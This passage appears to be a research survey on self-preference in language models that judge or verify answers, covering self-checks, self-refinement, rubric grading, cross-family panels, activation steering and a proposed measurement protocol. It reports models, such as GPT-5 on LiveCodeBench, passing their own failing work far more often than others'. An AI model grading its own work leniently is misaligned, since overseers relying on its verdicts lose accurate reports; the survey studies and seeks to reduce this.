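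This is good evidence that a self-check can miss errors that the same model would catch in another model's answers, but it doesn't show that the models favor their own writing. When the models answered the questions again without seeing the original answer, 79.0% of the new answers matched the original error or were compatible with it, so many of the false acceptances may come from a repeated mistake. The regression adjusts for how convincing each solver's errors are in general, but not for whether another model's wrong answer matches the verifier's own.

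The effect may also be this large only for medical images, where a correct answer can depend on a small visual detail. In a comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical questions than on general ones.

*Hard2Verify* tests stronger models on written proofs. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labeling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent competition problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and each model judged steps from all three.

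GPT-5 and Gemini were both more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it. Gemini accepted 92.86% of its own correct steps but only 85.09% of GPT-5's, while GPT-5's acceptance rate depended less on which model wrote the step. A preference for its own reasoning could explain Gemini's result, but GPT-5's correct steps may also be harder for Gemini to follow.

When proofs contained wrong steps, Gemini and GPT-5 both missed the most errors in Gemini's proofs. Gemini's errors therefore seem harder to find, so self-preference need not explain why Gemini missed so many of its own. All three verifiers caught errors most easily in proofs by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver.

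The same benchmark shows that false acceptance can be high even when the verifier is unrelated to the author. No Llama model wrote any of the steps, and Llama-3.3-70B judged them with a balanced accuracy of 54.28%. That figure and its score on a related measure imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the wrong ones.

### Choosing among one's own answers

An older line of research asked whether models can pick their best answer from several attempts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested 14 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several versions of Llama 2 and 3, on math, trivia, truthfulness and instruction following. Each model answered a question several times and then chose the best of its answers. The measure was:

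Difference = score of the chosen answer − score of an answer picked at random

Jiang and colleagues concluded that models were not reliably better at judging their own answers than at producing them. In 54 of 56 experiments, the answers that models chose from their own outputs were not significantly better than random ones. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose only from 93.6% to 94.3% on grade-school math problems, and Llama 2 7B's fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on trivia.

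Self-preference probably does not explain most of this result. The model was choosing among its own answers, so raising all their scores equally would not change its choice. If it gave a larger bonus to its most typical answers, it would behave roughly like a majority vote over its samples, which often raises accuracy but lowers it on questions where the model usually makes the same mistake.

The candidates may also have been too similar. If all of a model's answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, even a perfect judge can't improve on a random choice. A model that is right 93.6% of the time also leaves little room for improvement.

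In a further experiment, Jiang and colleagues made the wrong candidates easier to reject. For math, they multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100, and for trivia they substituted answers to other questions. The models then chose much better, so they evidently understood the task. But the models also wouldn't have given these new wrong answers themselves, so they may have chosen better because the errors were easier to spot or because they didn't believe them. Using another model's wrong answers of similar difficulty would help to separate these explanations.

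In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and found more benefit from self-verification. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the model score them, and kept the highest-scoring ones. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers, so it is closely related to verifier gain. They also calculated a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible.

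On math problems, the smallest models gained nothing, while medium and large models improved when they reasoned before scoring. The relative gap grew steadily with training compute, but the ordinary gap did not. On trivia questions, the gap was under one percentage point for every model, probably because checking a fact requires the same knowledge as recalling it. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and selecting among its answers added 17 points.

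Lu and colleagues found no such growth with model strength and suggest that the difference arises because Song and colleagues used older models. The choice of measure may also explain some of it. In the table above, with the same verifier throughout, the self-check's gain falls from 7.7 to 1.4 points as the solver improves, while its share of the possible gain rises from 19% to 28%. The same model can therefore show a rising relative gap and a flat or falling ordinary gap.

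Song and colleagues also found that models gave their own answers 10 out of 10 more often than any other score, and the paper describes this as a self-bias. It could equally be general leniency, since there are no scores for other models' answers to compare. Either way, if a model gives most of its answers the top score, those scores are of little use for choosing among them.

### Bias over rounds of self-refinement

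In self-refinement, a model's lenient verdict on one draft also affects the next. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, followed six models through repeated rounds of criticizing and rewriting their own work. In the main experiment, the models translated sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. Each model listed the errors in its translation, which produced a score from −25 to 0, and kept a new version only if this score improved. The researchers defined bias as the model's score minus a score based on human ratings or an automatic measure of quality.

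Over ten rounds, the bias on 50 Yoruba sentences rated by a graduate student rose from 8.06 to 14.6 points for GPT-4 and from 9.62 to 17.6 for Gemini. The translations became more fluent but not measurably more accurate. In one example, GPT-4 twice rewrote a mistranslated sentence about diabetic mice and raised its own score from −11 to 0, while the human score was −11 before and after.

Some of this growth would occur even if the models had no preference for their own text, because they kept whichever version they scored higher. Suppose two drafts are equally good, and each score is equally likely to be 3 points too high or 3 points too low, independently of the other. The higher score will be 1.5 points too high on average. With more drafts, the highest score is more likely to be too high. Consistent with this, when Llama 2 7B picked its best translation from a set of samples, its bias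 rose from 8.75 points with one sample to 20.9 with 32.

Another experiment in the same study suggests that models prefer their own style. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased 100 translations by a separate translation system. GPT-4 and Gemini had scored the originals too harshly, but all three models scored their paraphrases more generously, relative to quality, than the originals. The paraphrases were somewhat worse translations, so the models may have missed new errors in the smoother English.

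Jin and colleagues found that false acceptance also persists over several rounds. Their models answered a medical question, checked the answer and used the verdict as feedback, for five turns. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers were still wrong and accepted at the end. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them.

Errors in earlier drafts can also mislead a model even when it doesn't judge them favorably. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that GPT-OSS 20B became less accurate over repeated rounds of refinement, while majority voting over independent attempts steadily improved its accuracy. The paper attributes the decline to wrong drafts in the context, which lead later reasoning toward the same errors. If this is the only cause, a wrong draft by another model should reduce accuracy as much as the model's own, whereas self-preference would make the model's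 own draft more harmful.

Self-verification can also stop helping when a model trains on the answers it accepts. Song and colleagues repeatedly had Qwen1.5 models answer math problems, filter the answers and train on those they kept. The generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. The models also produced a narrower range of answers, so they solved fewer problems when allowed many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognize rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones. A fixed false acceptance rate would have a similar effect, because the errors that survive each round are the ones the model already accepts.

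## Ways to reduce self-preference, and what each leaves in place

Disguising who wrote an answer weakens self-preference somewhat, and comparing only answers of equal quality makes the bias easier to measure. Neither changes how the judging model works. Developers can also ask the judge narrower questions, let it reason before it gives a verdict, replace it with other models, or alter its internal activations.

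### Yes/no criteria

A judge's own preferences can easily influence an overall verdict. Many newer benchmarks therefore use a rubric, a list of specific requirements, and have the judge decide whether an answer meets each one. Pombal and colleagues tested whether this prevents self-preference when a program can check every requirement. They used the instructions in IFEval, such as avoiding commas, and the 5,685 programming tests from LiveCodeBench on which GPT-5 so often marked its own failing answers as passing. The same 12 models, from five families, wrote the answers and judged them one requirement at a time.

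The table shows how often six of the judges marked an answer as meeting a requirement that it had failed. "Others" means models from other families.

| Judge | IFEval, own | IFEval, others | LiveCodeBench, own | LiveCodeBench, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9% | 14.9% | 38.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.1% | 18.5% | 19.9% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.9% | 36.6% | 29.7% | 16.6% |
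| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.1% | 70.6% | 77.8% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 80.0% | 61.7% | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.9% | 87.6% | 52.3% | 50.9% |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges passed their own failures more often than those of other families, but the difference was statistically significant for only two, Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B. GPT-5's figure is just 7 of 32 failures. On LiveCodeBench, the difference was significant for eight judges.

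Objective requirements can be hard for a model to check. A program can reliably detect whether an answer contains a comma, but on IFEval, Gemma 3 27B wrongly passed most of the answers that broke a requirement, regardless of which model wrote them. A precise criterion removes disagreement about what counts as a good answer, but the judge can still misread the answer or repeat the mistake it made when writing it.

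Among the open models tested on IFEval, self-preference was clearly strongest when the judge compared two answers directly. Judging each requirement yes or no did about as well as giving the whole answer a single score, so splitting the judgment into parts had no clear advantage.

Self-preference was worst on items from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written requirements, many of which are subjective. A regression estimated how much each type of item increased a judge's tendency to grade its own answers more generously than the majority of five models did. For items about communication, the odds of an overly generous verdict on the judge's own answer rose by a further factor of 6.5, though the 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 38. The factor was about 2 for emergency referrals and global health, and 1.08 for items that describe a fault, such as being too wordy. These biases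 can change a ranking. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11.

Developers can also drop requirements that judges often disagree on, which reduced self-preference on IFEval. This removes ambiguous requirements but keeps those on which all the judges make the same mistake.

### Reasoning before the verdict

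Judges often reply with a single letter. When Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues let five of their judges reason in writing first, all five chose their own wrong answers less often on both the math and the factual questions. Versions of these models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length mostly did even better in their tests. But these versions also gave different answers and failed different questions, so the extra improvement may not come from longer reasoning alone.

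Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with matched wrong answers from other models and found inconsistent effects. The table compares the two studies' MATH500 results for each judge before and after it was allowed to reason. The second column comes from Wei-Lin Chen's study and the last two from Roytburg's.

| Judge | Chose own wrong answer | Average vote for own wrong answer | Difference from matched answer (points) |
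|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 19.3% | 49.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% → 27.0% | 35.7% → 45.9% | −2.8 → 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% → 56.2% | 49.1% → 46.6% | 12.4 → 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% → 22.8% | 32.9% → 16.2% | −4.7 → −7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3% → 21.2% | 21.4% → 29.4% | −3.8 → 4.4 |

The two studies differ even before any subtraction, so the matched control can't fully explain their disagreement. One likely cause is how they treat a judge whose choice changes when the answers swap places. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in which its own answer is wrong. It picks its own answer in both orders 20 times, picks the right answer in both orders 40 times, and changes its choice with the order 40 times. Wei-Lin Chen's method counts the changed verdicts as ties, which gives 20%. Roytburg's method averages the two orders, which gives about 40%. If reasoning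 turns consistent votes for the judge's own answer into ties or changed verdicts, the rate under Wei-Lin Chen's method will fall much further than the rate under Roytburg's.

Reasoning looks more helpful on the other tasks than on math. On the factual questions, the difference from the matched answers fell for all five judges, from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama-3.3-70B. On the coding questions, it fell for four of the five. Roytburg and colleagues nevertheless describe self-preference on the factual questions as rising overall. That description fits how often judges voted for their own wrong answers, which rose for four of the five, but it doesn't fit the difference. The runs with reasoning also covered far more examples (591 instead of 58 for Llama-3.3-70B on factual questions), which may account for some of the change.

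A judge can also become more accurate without becoming less biased toward its own answers. Suppose reasoning lowers a judge's acceptance rate from 60% to 40% for its own wrong answers, and from 50% to 30% for matched wrong answers from other models. The judge makes fewer mistakes, but it still favors its own answers by 10 percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates rises from 1.2 to 1.33.

This could explain what Pombal and colleagues found when they varied the reasoning effort of two judges on IFEval. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% at low effort, while its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56. Raising the effort further made little difference. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.47 and 1.71 at every setting. The study found no sign that reasoning reduces the bias, though the intervals are too wide to conclude that it makes the bias worse.

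Khullar and colleagues measured a different effect, the gap between how harmful Claude Sonnet 4 rated its own insecure patches in a new conversation and in the one that had produced them. Raising the limit on the model's reasoning did not consistently shrink this gap. Reasoning might improve both ratings without bringing them closer together. The test covered only one model and one kind of rating.

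Reasoning is therefore worth using to make verdicts more accurate, especially on problems the judge can work through step by step. There is much less evidence that reasoning removes the extra credit a judge gives its own work.

### Judges from other families and mixed panels

Using a judge from a model family that isn't in the comparison removes any preference for its own wording and any leniency toward its own earlier turns, because none of the answers are its own. Verifiers from other families also tend to improve accuracy more than self-checking does. But an outside judge can still make the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

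Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this kind of similarity affects verdicts. Their measure compares how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions with how often unrelated models of the same accuracy would:

Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option another 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on 65.3% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.28. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, but works the same way.

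Nine verifiers then checked answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, this time without the multiple-choice options or an answer key. Verifiers accepted more answers from models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%). The relationship held for all nine verifiers after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The control is imperfect because it uses accuracy on the multiple-choice version, whereas the verifiers saw the written answers.

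Like *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If this continues, choosing a judge from a different developer will offer less protection among the strongest models. A better approach is to measure how often the candidate judge and the model under test give the same wrong answers, and choose a judge with little overlap.

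A panel bases each verdict on several judges instead of one. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of the largest judge from each of their five model families. On LiveCodeBench, this cut GPT-5's ratio from 20 to 4.2, meaning that the panel was still 4.2 times as likely to pass GPT-5's failures as those of models from other families. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, the changes were small and not significant.

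The remaining factor of 4.2 may have little to do with self-preference. GPT-5 has one vote in five, so the panel passes a failed program only if at least two judges from other families pass it. GPT-5's bugs may be harder to see. The panel was less than half as likely to pass Gemma 3 27B's failed programs as those of models from other families, presumably because Gemma's bugs were more obvious.

Panels work best when their members make different mistakes. If each of five verifiers independently accepts 30% of wrong answers, a majority will accept only about 16%. If all five accept the same wrong answers, the majority will accept 30%, no better than a single verifier. The real panel fell between these two cases. On requirements that every model had failed, its members passed the same failures more often than chance would predict.

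Pombal and colleagues attribute the panel's success mainly to accurate judges and, to a lesser extent, to a variety of model families. Their regression doesn't support this explanation. It predicts the average bias of the judges when each works alone, not the bias of their combined vote, and it links more accurate judges to a higher average bias.

Including a competitor on the panel can also mask that model's bias. On HealthBench, GPT-OSS 120B appeared neutral, with a ratio of 1.00, when the reference was the majority vote of five models that included it. The ratio was 1.26 when its family's vote was removed. Developers can exclude a competitor's own family from the panel when scoring it, but the panels scoring different competitors will then differ in strictness.

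### Steering the judge's activations

Researchers can also try to suppress self-preference inside the model. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) added a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it compared its news summaries with GPT-3.5's. They used the votes of three other models to judge which summary was better.

They built the vectors in two ways. The averaging method subtracts the model's average activations during biased verdicts from those during unbiased ones. The optimization method adjusts the vector until the model favors the other summary in cases where it had wrongly preferred its own. For comparison, they fine-tuned the judge on examples of right and wrong verdicts.

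The table shows the share of verdicts that each method reversed. The last column applies those shares to a hypothetical judge that gets 80 of 100 pairs right. The judge correctly chooses its own summary 50 times and the other summary 30 times, and it wrongly chooses its own 20 times.

| Method | Undeserved self-votes reversed | Deserved self-votes reversed | Correct votes for the other reversed | Correct out of 100 |
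|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | 49 |
| Optimization, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 61 |
| Averaging, authors labeled | 97% | 93% | 20% | 47 |
| Optimization, authors labeled | 23% | 78% | 83% | 21 |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% | 82 |
| Always choosing the other summary (hypothetical) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50 |

The 97% result is real, but the two averaged vectors act much like a rule that the judge must vote against its own summary. The way the researchers built the vectors may explain this. If most of the unbiased verdicts were votes for GPT-3.5, the average difference would reflect the choice of GPT-3.5's summary as much as the absence of bias. Fine-tuning reversed only half of the undeserved votes, but it is the only method in the table that would improve this judge's accuracy.

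A written reminder about self-preference reversed none of the model's undeserved votes for its own outputs. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that the steering vectors disturb correct verdicts, and suggest that self-preference may involve several directions in the model's activations or a nonlinear pattern. They tested steering mainly on one small model and one kind of text. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which users of most commercial models don't have.

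### A protocol for comparing generation and judging

Researchers can combine several of these precautions to compare how well a model judges with how well it generates. To test model A, they also need model B, which is about as accurate as A but comes from another family, and model C, from a third family, as an outside judge.

1. **Collect answers and label them.** A and B answer the same questions, and an answer key or test suite marks each answer right or wrong. This keeps a judge's taste from deciding which answers are good.
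2. **Match the answers.** For each of A's answers, use B's answer to the same question if it has the same outcome. This separates A's leniency toward itself from its general difficulty with the question.
3. **Hide the authors.** Remove names and put all the answers in one format, so that labels and reputations can't affect the verdict. The writing style may still give the author away.
4. **Start a fresh conversation for every verdict.** Present each answer in the user's message, including A's own. This removes the leniency that comes from seeing an answer in the model's earlier turn.
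5. **Ask whether each answer is correct.** Report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, for A's answers and for B's. A single accuracy figure can hide a verifier that accepts almost everything.
6. **Compare answers in pairs, in both orders.** Set A's and B's wrong answers against the same correct answer from a fourth model. Report changed verdicts separately, so that neither position bias nor the rule for ties can pass for self-preference.
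7. **Have C repeat every judgment.** C's verdicts show whether A's mistakes are harder to spot than B's.

Suppose steps 5 and 7 give these acceptance rates:

| Verifier | A's right answers | B's right answers | A's wrong answers | B's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| C | 92% | 91% | 45% | 35% |

Model A accepts its own wrong answers 20 percentage points more often than model B's. Model C also accepts A's wrong answers more often than B's, by 10 points, so about half of A's gap probably reflects mistakes that are hard to spot. The other 10 points are the best estimate of A's extra leniency toward its own errors. This estimate would be too low if C tends to make the same mistakes as A, which the researchers can check by having C answer the questions too.

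A's balanced accuracy is 67.5% on its own answers and 75% on B's. If A solves 60% of the questions, these figures don't show that it judges better than it generates, because a verifier that guesses has a balanced accuracy of 50%, while a model that guesses on open questions gets almost nothing right. Verifier gain is a more useful comparison. If the rates in the table hold for all of A's answers, keeping only the answers A accepts would raise accuracy from 60% to 70.4%, and keeping only those C accepts would raise it to 75.4%.

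The remaining 10 points could still come from A's style or from a mistaken belief that A repeats when it judges. To tell these causes apart, the researchers can analyze the failures where A and B gave the same wrong answer separately from those where they gave different wrong answers.

This analysis needs many questions that both models got wrong. With 250, the 10-point estimate would have a standard error of about 6 points if the verdicts were independent, and the researchers would need about 400 to distinguish it from zero. A strong model may fail so few questions that the researchers have to choose a harder set.
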